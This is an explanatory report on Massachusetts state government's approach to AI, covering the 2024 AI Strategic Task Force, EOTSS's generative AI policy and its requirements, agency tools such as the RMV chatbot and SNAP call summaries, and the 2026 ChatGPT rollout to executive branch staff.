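# The Massachusetts AI Strategic Task Force and state government's own use of generative AI

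## The task force and the office that sets the state's AI rules

The Massachusetts Artificial Intelligence Strategic Task Force was a panel of 26 executives, academics, public officials and others who advised Governor Maura Healey on AI during 2024. Healey created it that February and received its report in December. Most of its work concerned the state's economy, specifically how companies, universities and startups in Massachusetts could build, adopt and make money from AI. Healey also asked it to consider, as a smaller question, how state agencies could use AI.

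The Executive Office of Technology Services and Security (EOTSS), the state's central technology office, had the power to settle that smaller question. Its rules bind the executive branch, meaning the offices and agencies under the governor. While the task force was still meeting, EOTSS wrote guidelines for agencies on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. In February 2026 the state began giving ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to an executive branch workforce of about 40,000.

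Jason Snyder, the technology secretary, co-chaired the task force and ran EOTSS at the same time, so the two bodies are easy to confuse. Their legal powers were very different, because the task force could advise the governor and EOTSS could tell an agency what to do.

### What the governor asked for

Healey's administration suggested the idea in an economic development plan in December 2023. Snyder and Yvonne Hao, the economic development secretary, were to lead an advisory council. Its work could range from regulating AI in government operations to helping the life sciences, health technology and finance, according to Axios' *Massachusetts' AI gameplan takes shape* (2023). Two months later, the Massachusetts Governor's Office's *Governor Healey Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Task Force* (2024) focused on business, describing the mission as recommending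 how the state could support businesses adopting AI and startups trying to grow.

The order was broader than the announcement. Executive Order 629, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Massachusetts EO 629 (AI Strategic Task Force)* (2024), sets five objectives. Three concern industry partnerships, public investment and jobs. Another is to recommend policies, guidelines or frameworks for responsible AI development and use "for the state", including on bias, privacy, security and misuse. The last is to find where AI could help executive branch agencies work better. Healey required a written report with recommendations on every objective. The members were unpaid advisers with no power to buy, approve or forbid software.

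Accounts of the launch differ on the date of the order and the number of members. The likeliest explanation is that Healey signed Order 628 on 14 February and replaced it with Order 629 a day later to make room for organized labor. The version of the announcement that Senator Michael Moore (2024), a task force member, posted on 15 February lists 25 people, none of them from organized labor. The governor's office later amended its own release to add a member, and the only name on its list that is missing from Moore's is Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation. That makes 26, the figure in the task force's final report. Order 629 is dated 15 February, reserves a seat for labor, and rescinds Order 628, which has the same title in the list kept by the Massachusetts Trial Court Law Libraries (2022). However, the final report gives 14 February as the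 date of Order 629.

Besides Hao and Snyder, the co-chairs were Michael Milligan, chief information officer of the University of Massachusetts system, and Santiago Garces, who held the same job for the City of Boston. Two state legislators sat on the panel. Most of the other seats went to universities, investors and companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No member came from an agency that deals with the public every day, such as MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program.

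### Who could bind an agency

EOTSS draws its authority from chapter 7D of the Massachusetts General Laws. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2*, the governor appoints a secretary who supervises the information technology of state agencies, and "all executive department agencies shall, and other state agencies may, adhere" to the office's policies. Compliance is therefore mandatory for agencies under the governor and optional for other state agencies. The duty to comply applies despite any executive order to the contrary, so Order 629 could not have moved this authority to the task force.

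Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3*, EOTSS sets policy for all technology purchases, approves agencies' technology budget requests, and can buy on behalf of agencies, impose special requirements on vendors, and issue directives that bind every executive agency. The Legislature's *Section 7A* lets other executive offices do their own technology work only to the extent that EOTSS approves it. With these powers, EOTSS can write AI rules without a task force.

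The revision table in the Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security (EOTSS) *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) dates the first version, a set of guidelines, to 12 April 2024. That was eight weeks after Healey announced the task force and eight months before the task force reported. At the end of January 2025, EOTSS turned the guidelines into a binding policy (the GenAI policy) covering areas including human review, labeling, privacy and purchasing. The office's web page for the policy, *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative AI Policy* (2025), lists section 2 of chapter 7D as its referenced source, not Order 629.

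In January 2024, before the task force existed, Healey filed the FutureTech Act, a technology borrowing bill that became law that July. The final bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to provide for the future information technology needs of Massachusetts* (2024), authorizes about $1.26 billion, including $25 million for AI and machine learning systems in state agencies. Legislators placed the $25 million under the Executive Office for Administration and Finance, the state's budget office, but required projects to follow EOTSS directives and have EOTSS approval. The budget office must report on the spending to the state auditor and legislative committees every year until 2030. The act gives the task force no role, although StateScoop, a trade publication, reported that it would share in overseeing these projects.

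Some senators proposed a different arrangement when the Senate debated that bill on 6 June 2024. Bruce Tarr, the Republican leader, moved to write the task force into law, have it advise the legislature as well as the governor, and add a sixth objective, "recommending standards for the use of AI in state government". Moore went further and proposed a control board inside EOTSS that would survey and list the automated decision systems government uses, limit them by regulation, and have the power to ban some uses. Violations would have carried fines of up to $1,000 a day. The Senate rejected both amendments, and the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2024) gives no reasons. The Senate did adopt an amendment requiring the annual accounting.

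Those votes matter for reading the task force's later work because the Senate considered and rejected an explicit mandate to recommend standards for government. Judging by his amendment, Moore, a sitting member of the task force, thought that government use of AI needed a regulator with powers the task force did not have.

### Fifteen working groups and a 23-page report

The task force worked in phases over about nine months. According to its final report, published by the state as *Massachusetts AI Hub*, members first led nine working groups, each of which brought in people from industry and produced recommendations for one sector of the economy. Six more groups then took up issues that had come up in several sectors. The fifteen groups had nearly 250 participants and held about 30 meetings, or about two each. In the last phase, the task force turned the groups' findings into the report.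 The members were not unanimous, and the report does not identify their disagreements.

The written account of this process does not describe a group on state government's own operations. The nine sector groups almost certainly did not include one, since their assignment was "leading Massachusetts industries", and the examples Healey's office had given in February were education, health care, life sciences, robotics and financial services. The six later groups probably did not include one either, since the report describes their topics as issues that "stretched across industries". This is less certain, and one of them may have touched on government purchasing.

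The report's central recommendation is the Massachusetts AI Hub, a partnership between government, universities and business that would give researchers and companies shared computing power and data. The task force also proposed research grants, a fund for startups, help for small and medium-sized businesses adopting AI, and training for workers. Much of this was foreseeable, because on the day Healey announced the task force, she also said she would ask the legislature for $100 million to create an "Applied AI Hub".

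Two short passages in the 23-page document, roughly 240 words in total, cover state government as a user of AI. In the first, at the end of a chapter on the Hub's principles, the task force recommended that state government "continue to adopt AI solutions" that save effort and serve residents well. It credited the executive branch with "already leading the way" and said that the state, as a customer, "has set procurement standards" to make AI products responsible and effective. It also cited accountability and transparency measures for outside vendors and a wider policy framework on data security and privacy. Finally, it called for continuing talks with state and federal lawmakers.

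This praise is hard to check because the task force did not name the procurement standards or cite a document. It may have meant EOTSS's April 2024 guidelines, but the policy that made them binding came more than a month after the task force's December 2024 statement. It may also have meant the state's general contract terms for technology vendors. Either way, Snyder co-chaired the task force and ran the office it praised, so the passage carries little weight as an outside assessment.

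The second passage is four sentences at the end of a discussion of AI adoption in the private sector. The task force saw an opportunity for Massachusetts to lead in AI adoption across state government while protecting residents' privacy and following the state's existing worker and consumer protections. Its one concrete idea was to use the state's buying power. "Enhanced procurement policies" could influence how vendors handle AI and data, and strategic purchases could help local companies as well as the state's own operations. The task force did not say what an enhanced policy would require. The same discussion proposes a program of workshops, consulting, subsidies and pilot projects for small and medium-sized businesses.

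The report's summary of recommendations includes neither passage. The task force did not name any agency that should adopt AI, any task agencies should use it for, or any use that should be off limits. This does little to address Order 629's objective on executive branch agencies. The appendix's survey of competing states mentions that California's governor had ordered a process for evaluating and deploying AI within state government, but the task force proposed no counterpart for Massachusetts.

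The report also doesn't recommend OpenAI, or any other vendor or product, for state use, either in the body or in the appendix. It mentions ChatGPT once in the text, in a caption about how much electricity AI servers could consume by 2027. It mentions OpenAI once, in an appendix entry on California that also lists Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

### The promised input and the end of the task force

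Set side by side, the dates show two lines of work that ran in parallel and seldom touched.

| Date | Task force | Rules and money for state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | Healey files the FutureTech Act |
| 14–15 February 2024 | Healey creates the task force | |
| 12 April 2024 | | EOTSS issues guidelines on generative AI |
| 6 June 2024 | Senate declines to write the task force into law | Senate declines to create a control board for automated decisions |
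| July 2024 | | FutureTech Act becomes law, with $25 million for agencies' AI projects |
| 19 December 2024 | Task force presents its report; Healey announces the AI Hub | |
| 18 January 2025 | Order 629 runs out | |
| 31 January 2025 | | GenAI policy takes effect |

The state's later descriptions also present the task force as focused on the economy. EOTSS's *Artificial Intelligence at the Commonwealth* describes the FutureTech money for government operations, then introduces the task force with the word "separately", as an effort aimed at economic growth. NASCIO's *MA Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the state's account of its AI work for the national association of state technology chiefs, describes the task force's purpose as helping businesses in key industries adopt AI.

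The one formal link between the task force and EOTSS was a promise, made twice in the GenAI policy, that EOTSS would update its rules with input from the task force. No published document shows that it received any. The policy's revision table lists the January 2025 changes as reformatting, a revised inventory requirement and the conversion from guidelines to policy. The task force's report neither reviews the guidelines nor proposes amendments to them. Snyder may have carried ideas from one body to the other, but a revision table would not record that.

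The promise to consult the task force had probably become impossible to keep by the time the policy took effect. Order 629 was to stay in force until 30 days after the task force delivered its report. Senator Michael Moore's *Governor Announces Massachusetts AI Hub to Advance Innovation* (2024) dates the presentation to the governor to 19 December, so the order would have expired on 18 January 2025. EOTSS issued the policy about thirteen days later. It most likely copied the promise unedited from the April guidelines, which appeared when the task force was two months old.

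The task force's main recommendation, the AI Hub, outlived it. Pressman (2024) reported in The Boston Globe's *State looks to spend $100 million on race to smarter AI* that Healey placed the Hub at the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative, a quasi-public economic development agency, with $100 million from that year's economic development bill. The Massachusetts AI Hub's *About MA AI Hub* describes it as a "neutral convener" with a mission of innovation, economic growth, workforce development and public good. That mission does not include supervising how state agencies use AI, which remained EOTSS's responsibility under the same chapter of law as before.

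## What the generative AI policy requires of agencies and employees

The Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security set out its main rules for agencies in its seven-page GenAI policy (AI.001). The policy contains both requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should"). Some safeguards, such as having a second person review AI output, are recommended but not required.

### Who and what the policy covers

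The policy binds every executive office and the departments, boards and commissions within it, along with their employees, contractors, consultants, vendors and interns, including volunteers. Other public bodies must follow it only in their use of EOTSS services, such as the mass.gov website. EOTSS also expects any AI rules those bodies write for themselves to be at least as protective. It probably can't enforce that, because chapter 7D makes its policies optional for state agencies outside the executive branch.

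The policy defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human purposes. That would include software that scores benefit applications for signs of fraud. However, nearly all its duties apply only to generative AI.

Agencies have already built AI tools that probably don't generate content in the policy's sense. EOTSS's *GenAI* (2025), a slide deck for a state purchasing expo, lists the winners of an AI showcase for agencies. One winning tool predicts child support payments, and another uses MassHealth claims to identify members who may become expensive to cover. Agencies developed both in the AI sandbox, a closed EOTSS environment for building and testing AI tools, and sandbox users must follow the GenAI policy. A predictive tool that an agency bought or built elsewhere would still have to meet the state's security policies, but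 the GenAI policy's rules on fact-checking and labeling would not clearly apply.

State law does little to fill this gap. The state law libraries' guide, *Massachusetts law about artificial intelligence*, lists no statute on agencies' automated decisions as of February 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state has no comprehensive AI statute and relies on existing consumer protection, discrimination and privacy law. Senator Moore proposed a control board that would have covered automated decision systems, but the Senate rejected it.

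### Principles, duties and advice

The policy begins with nine principles:

- reliability, meaning regular checks that output is accurate
- safety and security, including human control of the system
- accountability of users for what they do with AI
- transparency, meaning records of testing, data and modeling
- explainability, so that people can understand a system's output
- privacy protection from the earliest stage of a project
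- fairness, including checks for harmful bias
- "know your content", meaning labels on AI output
- public benefit, meaning better and more equitable services

EOTSS says these principles "largely track" the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first seven match NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy, with some regrouping, and EOTSS added the last two. Most of the principles are aims, but one is a flat prohibition: generative AI "must not endanger human life, health, property or the environment".

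Agencies must have a continuous process for fact-checking AI content and having people verify it. That process "should" include several levels of internal review and approval. Employees must reasonably evaluate AI output for errors and bias.

Agencies must also label AI content conspicuously and describe how staff reviewed and edited it. The sample labels name the tool, print the prompt and identify the person who edited the content. The policy does not exempt minor uses, so on a literal reading an agency must label even a three-line email that a chatbot drafted. Agencies must take reasonable care not to release copyrighted material without attribution or the necessary rights, which includes consulting their lawyers.

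Employees must consult their agency's legal and security teams before putting personal or other regulated data into a generative AI system. The policy doesn't require those teams' approval, so an objection from the lawyers would not automatically stop the project. Agencies must protect the data according to its sensitivity, and they "should" use only as much of it as the task needs.

The policy is stricter about meeting recorders. Employees may not use an AI tool to record or transcribe a meeting unless agency counsel approves or the agency's recording policy allows it. Goguen (2025), who directs the MassHire Department of Career Services, applied this rule to the state's job centers and local workforce boards in *Artificial Intelligence Generated information and AI Recording Tools*. Goguen named Read.ai and Otter.ai as tools that staff may not use without counsel's prior approval. Every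 participant must consent before an authorized recording starts, and organizers must check the attendance list during meetings and remove any unauthorized tool. Goguen also warned that recordings may be public records, and that a third party holding a recording of sensitive information could count as a reportable data breach.

Employees must use their state email address for any AI account they use for work, unless they have prior approval to do otherwise.

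An agency must notify the state's Chief Technology Officer and seek approval before buying generative AI software or services, whatever the price. EOTSS (2025) reports that technology purchases in general need the Chief Information Officer's approval only above $200,000. The generative AI rule does not clearly cover free tools, and when a vendor includes generative AI in a broader product, EOTSS only "reserves the right" to review the contract.

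Finally, EOTSS commits itself to providing an AI catalog that lists each generative AI tool approved for state use.

### A worked example: health data in a letter

Suppose a benefits analyst wants to summarize a resident's file, which includes health data, with an AI tool and use the summary in a letter to the resident. The case is realistic. CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data* points out that an assistant would need access to records such as medical histories to help staff process benefits. The policy would apply as follows.

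| Stage | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the tool | Agency seeks the Chief Technology Officer's approval before buying | Must |
| Opening an account | Analyst uses a state email address | Must |
| Before entering the file | Analyst consults the agency's legal and security teams | Must |
| Before entering the file | Analyst consults the state's chief privacy or security officer | May |
| Entering the file | Analyst leaves out data the summary does not need | Should |
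| Entering the file | Agency protects the data as privacy law and state security standards require | Must |
| Checking the summary | Analyst looks for errors and bias | Must |
| Checking the summary | Other staff review and approve it | Should |
| Sending the letter | Agency labels the AI content and describes its review and editing | Must |

The analyst could not test the idea on the real file in the sandbox. EOTSS's *AI Innovation Roadmap* (2024) gives "No state sensitive data allowed" as an example of the sandbox's terms, so a test would need an invented file or one without sensitive details. If the agency is subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, it would also need a contract governing how the vendor handles health data. EOTSS tries to negotiate those terms once, in a master agreement covering all such agencies' purchases.

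The policy's sample label for a summary prints the whole prompt, including the text that the tool summarized. An analyst who followed the sample exactly would reproduce the medical file in the letter. The agency would presumably omit the file, but the policy has no instruction for prompts that contain private data. It is also unclear whether the letter needs a label if the analyst reads the summary but writes every sentence of the letter without the tool.

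None of these steps deals with the decision that the letter communicates, which matters most to the resident. If the summary omits a diagnosis and the analyst denies a benefit as a result, the policy gives the resident no explanation or appeal beyond what benefits law already provides. Government Technology's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce* reports that the state is not using its AI assistant, a closed version of ChatGPT, to make decisions about eligibility or services. But a summary can influence a decision that a person formally makes, and the policy's only protection against that is the analyst's own checking.

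### From a required inventory to an optional request

EOTSS appears to have weakened the inventory requirement when it converted the April 2024 guidelines into a policy. According to Digital Government Hub's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Acceptable Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the guidelines, all agencies "must create a Generative AI Inventory". Under the January 2025 policy, EOTSS "may request" that agencies provide an inventory of the generative AI applications they are using, developing or starting to explore. The policy's revision table also lists a revised inventory requirement, which is consistent with this reading. The summary does not describe what the original inventory had to contain or when it was due, so the original requirement may have been light.

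Under the current wording, an agency that receives no request has no duty to keep a list of its AI tools. EOTSS can still learn about purchases through the approval rule, but that won't reveal tools that staff build themselves, and it may miss AI features that vendors add to existing software. One central catalog is arguably better than dozens of separate lists, but EOTSS could have required the lists and built the catalog from them. By contrast, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) made every state entity responsible for maintaining an inventory of generative AI. It also required solicitations to include language obliging vendors to identify any generative AI in what they offer.

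Renaming the guidelines a policy probably mattered less. Goguen's July 2025 notice still cited the "Guidelines" and treated them as a prohibition. As of June 2026, the web page of EOTSS's legal and privacy office also used the old name but described the document as a set of "minimum requirements".

### Enforcement and updates

The GenAI policy doesn't provide for penalties, audits or outside review. It is enforced mostly through the state's security policies, which it requires agencies to follow. One of these, EOTSS's *Enterprise Acceptable Use of Information Technology Policy* (2025), allows discipline up to dismissal for violations, subject to union agreements. An agency that can't comply must file a report that explains the risks, sets a deadline for dealing with them and names the people responsible.

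Other state documents reinforce the security rules. The Office of the Comptroller's *Highlights of IS.002 Acceptable Use of Information Technology Policy* warns departments to expect audits of their security controls. Standard language in state solicitations, reproduced by the bidding portal BidNet Direct, forbids agencies from deploying a system that breaks the security policies unless EOTSS gives written permission.

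These sanctions suit security failures much better than failures of honesty or accuracy. An employee who sends a medical file to an unauthorized service could be fired, but the GenAI policy sets no penalty for leaving the label off an AI-written letter. Discipline is possible indirectly, because the acceptable use policy also requires agencies to make their staff follow all enterprise policies, including the GenAI policy. However, someone would first have to notice the missing label, and the GenAI policy doesn't assign anyone to check.

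EOTSS reviews some projects itself. Its AI Risk Evaluation Group assesses planned uses and advises teams on reducing risk, according to EOTSS's *Commonwealth AI Center of Excellence* (2025). The GenAI policy does not mention this group. It also does not require a privacy impact assessment, a written review of what personal data a system handles, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. In February 2025, EOTSS's Privacy Office, which wrote the GenAI policy, was still piloting these assessments.

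In its May 2025 slides, EOTSS committed to updating the policy "annually at minimum", which would have meant a new version by the end of January 2026. As of June 2026, its page for the policy still carried the January 2025 date, and no later version appears to exist. EOTSS may have reviewed the text and decided not to change it. Even so, the Massachusetts Municipal Association was generous when it described the ChatGPT assistant, whose rollout began in February 2026, as subject to "regularly updated policies", because the policy had not changed in a year.

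EOTSS has added seven principles on its web page about AI: public service first; human oversight and responsibility; transparency and accountability; fairness, accessibility and inclusion; workforce empowerment; privacy and responsible data stewardship; and collaboration and continuous improvement. Unlike the policy's duties, they apply to AI systems in general, so they would cover the child support and MassHealth prediction tools. They also go further than the policy on some points. Every AI system that an agency deploys "must have clear public benefits", and EOTSS commits to involving "labor partners" as it refines the tools. But the page sets out no procedure for meeting the principles and refers agencies back to the GenAI policy for specific expectations.

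### Chatbot rules and employee training

The GenAI policy predates the AI assistant by a year, so the EOTSS Privacy Office wrote separate terms and conditions for the assistant. *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* sets out the practical rules. Use is voluntary and for state business only. Employees must verify what they enter and what the assistant produces, and they remain responsible for the result. They must use the license the state assigns them, and may not open a separate ChatGPT account with their state email address or use ChatGPT on a personal phone for work. Snyder, the technology secretary, calls the underlying rule "human at the helm" and has said workers will not be able to blame ChatGPT for mistakes, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees*.

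The FAQ assures employees that the assistant is not there to "actively monitor" their work, and that the state reviews activity logs only when needed and through proper legal and administrative processes. But the state's general acceptable use policy tells employees to expect no privacy on state communications systems, and it allows the state to monitor, record and investigate what they do there. Employees are safer assuming that a supervisor with a legitimate reason could read their prompts.

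Government Technology reported in its coverage of the rollout that the state prohibits public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on state-issued devices, but it did not cite a document. The GenAI policy does not contain this ban, and its email rule is written as if employees may open accounts with AI tools. The acceptable use policy does not mention chatbots. EOTSS may have issued the ban as a separate directive. The FAQ rules out other ChatGPT accounts for work, which supports part of the report, but it does not mention Gemini or Claude.

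EOTSS reviewed the terms and privacy policies of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and found that it does not comply with either the security policies or the GenAI policy, according to the Office of the Comptroller's *Information Data Security Standards Update*. The comptroller urged departments to tell staff not to use DeepSeek or similar platforms for work that exposes state data.

AI training is mostly optional. The GenAI policy does not require any, and accounts of what the state offers differ. EOTSS's 2025 description of the AI Center of Excellence lists "comprehensive AI training" for all 40,000-plus state employees as an initiative. That November, EOTSS (2025) announced a free five-module course on generative AI from the nonprofit InnovateUS, but only for its own staff. EOTSS's *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* offers hands-on training, self-paced material and an online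 Knowledge Center to everyone with a license for the assistant. The Massachusetts Municipal Association describes the rollout's training programs as optional. Cybersecurity training, by contrast, is compulsory every year for executive branch staff, and EOTSS tracks who has completed it.

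## The AI tools agencies have deployed and the administration's case for them

State agencies began building AI tools about two years before the governor announced ChatGPT for the whole executive branch. Most do one narrow job, such as searching a set of manuals. Blank (2026) counted 20 tools that state officials had announced, only three of which serve people outside state government, in *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Boston think tank Pioneer Institute. The true number is higher. An internal EOTSS survey lists at least 40 uses, according to The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye*, although EOTSS withheld the details of 31.

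### From the sandbox to daily use

In January 2024, EOTSS began placing Northeastern University students with agencies for six months at a time to build AI tools. Early that year it also opened the AI sandbox, which ran on Amazon's cloud service, to all executive branch employees. By May 2025 the sandbox's more than 150 users had built over 30 pilots, according to EOTSS's slides for the purchasing expo. The users came from every secretariat (a group of agencies under one cabinet secretary) but made up well under 1% of the workforce.

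EOTSS set up its AI Center of Excellence to coordinate this work. The center holds weekly sessions to evaluate agencies' project requests. An AI Council brings together AI leads from all 11 secretariats to share what they have learned. EOTSS later added student teams from UMass Amherst and Worcester Polytechnic Institute. It piloted Microsoft's Copilot assistant before choosing ChatGPT.

The path from idea to deployment is clearest for student projects. According to *What We've Built* (2026), a portfolio from Northeastern's AI for Impact program, a team works with agency staff to define the problem, builds a prototype in the agency's own cloud environment, tests it with users, and gives the agency a working tool and documentation. The Center of Excellence reviews each student project for ethics, privacy and state standards, and the agency gets the tool once the team has dealt with the feedback,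 according to EOTSS's *UMass Students Present AI Agency Projects to Governor Healey* (2025). EOTSS does not appear to have published its criteria for rejecting projects or the number of pilots it has dropped.

AI for Impact says that building tools inside the agency's cloud avoids long procurement cycles. That is an advantage, but the approach may also bypass the GenAI policy's requirement that purchases be approved.

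Less is public about how vendor-built tools reach agencies. EOTSS's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts IT Strategic Plan, 2026-2028* (2026) states that the office will not keep final approval over every AI project and will focus on setting standards "rather than enforcing compliance". EOTSS planned to have its Architecture Review Board evaluate high-risk and high-value projects, and then to develop a way to learn about them early. So in April 2026 it apparently had no dependable way to spot a risky project at the start, although one agency was already using AI on calls about food benefits.

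### Tools for drivers, engineers and buyers

The best-documented tools handle the least sensitive information, as The Shoestring also observed.

| Tool | Users | Information it draws on | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMV Virtual Assistant | The public | Published motor vehicle information | Live |
| Highway Engineer Knowledge Agent (HEKA) | Highway engineers | Transportation manuals and standards | Live |
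| Assistive Buyer Engine (ABE) | Procurement staff | Purchasing handbook, contract guides | Staff testing, January 2026 |
| OneL | State lawyers | Vendor proposals, standard state terms | Pilots, January 2026 |
| Food-benefit call summaries | Caseworkers | Live calls with residents | Pilot since December 2025 |
| MassHealth call summaries | Call center staff | Calls that include health data | Pilot |

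The Registry of Motor Vehicles (RMV) had a chatbot that could give only a few dozen prewritten answers. People asked roughly half a million questions a year, according to a case study by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. The RMV and the state's digital team built a new assistant ahead of the 2025 deadline for REAL ID, the federal standard for identity cards. People ask questions in ordinary language, and the assistant writes answers from the RMV's public information, so it does not need anyone's driving record. Other agencies can put the same chatbot on their own web pages, according to EOTSS's *Mass.gov Virtual Assistant Inquiry/Support*.

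By spring 2026 the RMV assistant had handled more than 200,000 inquiries. The state and its vendor, NeuroSoph, also credit it with 1,000 fewer calls a day and 200 fewer emails a week, figures that Blank repeats. The figure for calls is probably too high. Over about a year, 200,000 inquiries is roughly 800 per working day, so the assistant could not have caused the whole drop even if every inquiry replaced a call. Calls would also have fallen once the REAL ID deadline passed. Still, a chatbot that can answer most questions about licenses is very likely an improvement on one with a few dozen scripted replies.

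HEKA lets highway engineers ask questions such as which policies apply to building a bridge. It answers from the Department of Transportation's approved standards and links to the source documents so engineers can check each answer. AI for Impact reports that HEKA cut manual search time by 78%, but doesn't say how many engineers or searches that figure is based on. The department hired the two students who worked on HEKA. In all, the state hired eight of the twelve students in Northeastern's first cohort, one of the program's more solid results.

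The Operational Services Division, the state's procurement office, worked with Northeastern on two tools. ABE is a chatbot that answers questions about purchasing rules and statewide contracts. OneL compares a vendor's proposed terms with the state's own, flags conflicts, and marks up the document with references to the relevant sections. The division's *OSD's Process Innovations Earn National Recognition* (2026) reports that OneL cut the time attorneys spent on a first review by 83.33% in initial pilots.

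AI for Impact says attorneys had been spending up to six hours on each manual review. A fall from six hours to one is a cut of 83.33%, so the figure may come from a single rounded comparison rather than from timed reviews. The figure also covers only the first pass, and a missed conflict could later take up more time than the tool saved. The tools won a national procurement award in October 2025. Three months later, procurement staff were still testing ABE and had not released it to other departments.

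Students have built similar tools for other offices. MassHealth Helper uses training manuals and public web pages to answer enrollment staff's questions about eligibility rules. A UMass Amherst team built a tool that helps unemployment call center staff direct callers to the right resources. Blank argues that such tools speed up existing work, while the state could instead redesign programs so that fewer people need to call.

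### Summarizing calls about food benefits

In December 2025, the Department of Transitional Assistance (DTA) began piloting an AI tool on calls about eligibility for SNAP, the federal food assistance program. The consulting firm Accenture helped develop it. The Shoestring's account of state records and the department's answers describes the following steps:

1. The department notifies callers about the tool before connecting them to a staff member, and they can opt out.
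2. During the call, the tool transcribes the conversation in real time.
3. After the call, it generates a structured summary.
4. The caseworker reviews the summary and can edit it.
5. The caseworker saves it to BEACON, the system that holds the official record of each person's benefits.

The department does not keep the full transcript. This protects callers' privacy, since calls about food benefits can cover medical history or immigration status, but it makes errors harder to correct. If the tool leaves out a caller's rent increase and the caseworker doesn't notice, nobody can check the summary against the transcript later. The main safeguard is therefore the caseworker's review right after the call, though a busy caseworker would be most tempted to rush that step.

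The tool had processed about 400 calls by spring 2026, or a few per working day. Caseworkers use it voluntarily under a union agreement. The department hopes it will shorten calls, make notes more consistent and let caseworkers concentrate on the conversation, but it has not published results on any of these. The tool was already in use on real calls when the EOTSS survey still listed the plan for handling its interaction data as something to define during design.

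MassHealth is piloting a similar Accenture tool in the call center that identifies other insurers who should pay a member's medical bills first. Those calls include HIPAA-protected health data. Accenture hosts the project on its own servers, whereas DTA says it stores its summaries in state-owned systems. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because DTA's assurance covers only where the summaries are stored, not whose computers process the live speech.

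The Shoestring stresses that the MassHealth tool runs outside the state's sandbox. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because the sandbox is for experiments without sensitive data, and a tool that handles real medical calls would probably not belong there. The more important questions are what Accenture's contract allows the company to do with the data and whether anyone checks.

### ChatGPT for the executive branch

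Unlike these tools, which each do one job, the AI assistant is for general use. In 2025, the state sought bids for an assistant for "the daily work of more than 40,000 Executive Branch employees", according to BINJ's *Massachusetts Government To Procure A Chat-Based AI Assistant* (2025). Healey announced in February 2026 that the state had chosen ChatGPT. EOTSS staff received it first, in a small pilot meant to improve training and support, and other agencies were to follow over several months.

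Healey called Massachusetts the first state to deploy ChatGPT across its entire executive branch. The claim may be true of ChatGPT itself, but Blank considers it overstated because Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah had already built or bought general AI assistants for their employees. Vermont's also uses OpenAI's technology.

Use of the assistant is optional. The state suggests it for first drafts, outlines, research, translation, and summaries of documents and spreadsheets. Each agency has a contact person who handles problems and questions. Government Technology reported that residents do not talk to the assistant directly.

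The state has chosen to keep the assistant out of eligibility decisions, but the product itself does not prevent that use. According to Blank, the contract lets agencies connect their own systems and data to ChatGPT and build custom agents, which are versions of the assistant set up for a particular workflow. A future agent could therefore be involved much more closely in a benefits decision than the assistant is when it helps an employee with an email. Two consulting firms, Boston Consulting Group and Slalom, are to help agencies find uses for ChatGPT and train staff.

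The main stated safeguards are that the state's workspace is closed to other ChatGPT users and that the contract prohibits OpenAI from training models on state data. Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that managers cannot see their employees' prompts and that the state regularly checks whether the contract's protections are working. ChatGPT's memory feature may still carry details from one conversation to another, according to the *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*.

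Snyder also said that agencies with regulated data would get their own closed workspaces, including one that complies with HIPAA. The HIPAA workspace was still in development in spring 2026. Until it opens, staff presumably have to keep protected health data out of the assistant, so they can't use it for some of the health agencies' most time-consuming paperwork.

No count of the employees who actively use the assistant appears to have been published by October 2026. Blank found that the state had bought up to 30,000 licenses, enough for about three-quarters of the executive branch workforce, but employees with licenses may not use the assistant regularly. In October 2026, after several AI hacking incidents, officials defended the assistant's security (Smith, 2026, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*).

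EOTSS has not published a measure of the assistant's benefits either. Its strategic plan is to extend access to every secretariat, measure how much employees use the assistant, and set a target for increasing that use in the fiscal year that begins in July 2027. Frequent use would not show that the assistant saves time, because an employee might use it every day and spend as long correcting its drafts as it would have taken to write them.

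### The administration's argument

Snyder argues from the premise that AI will not go away. If so, the state can't keep its workforce from using it. Some employees will paste a resident's letter into a free chatbot even if the rules forbid it, and the state has no contract with that chatbot's owner. If the state bans public chatbots on its devices and supplies a closed one, it removes most of the temptation and gains a vendor it can hold to a contract.

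This is the administration's best argument, because it could be right even if the assistant saves no time. But it is weakened because the state has not published any estimate of how much unsanctioned use there was or whether it has fallen. An approved tool could also encourage cautious employees to enter data they would never have put into a public chatbot.

The administration also argues that demand for services is growing faster than staffing. Its critics partly agree. A spokesperson for SEIU Local 509, which represents DTA's call center workers, told The Shoestring that a huge number of calls to the department go unanswered every day. The union would prefer hiring more people, but an agency could do that and use AI as well.

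The assistant would not need to save much time to pay for itself. If the state uses all 30,000 licenses, its contract of roughly $4.3 million a year comes to about $143 per license a year, or less than three hours' work by an employee whose time costs $50 an hour. This leaves out the time employees spend on training and on checking the assistant's work, but the required savings are still small. Quite likely, many employees who draft documents for a living will save that much time, and many others will barely open the program.

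Snyder describes training as the administration's first priority and presents the assistant as a way to prepare workers for jobs that AI will change. He told CBS News that it does "a slice of the job" and does not replace the whole job. Practice on real work probably teaches people more than a course alone. Blank supports the rollout but doubts that general ChatGPT training will help employees much, because what they need to learn depends on the task.

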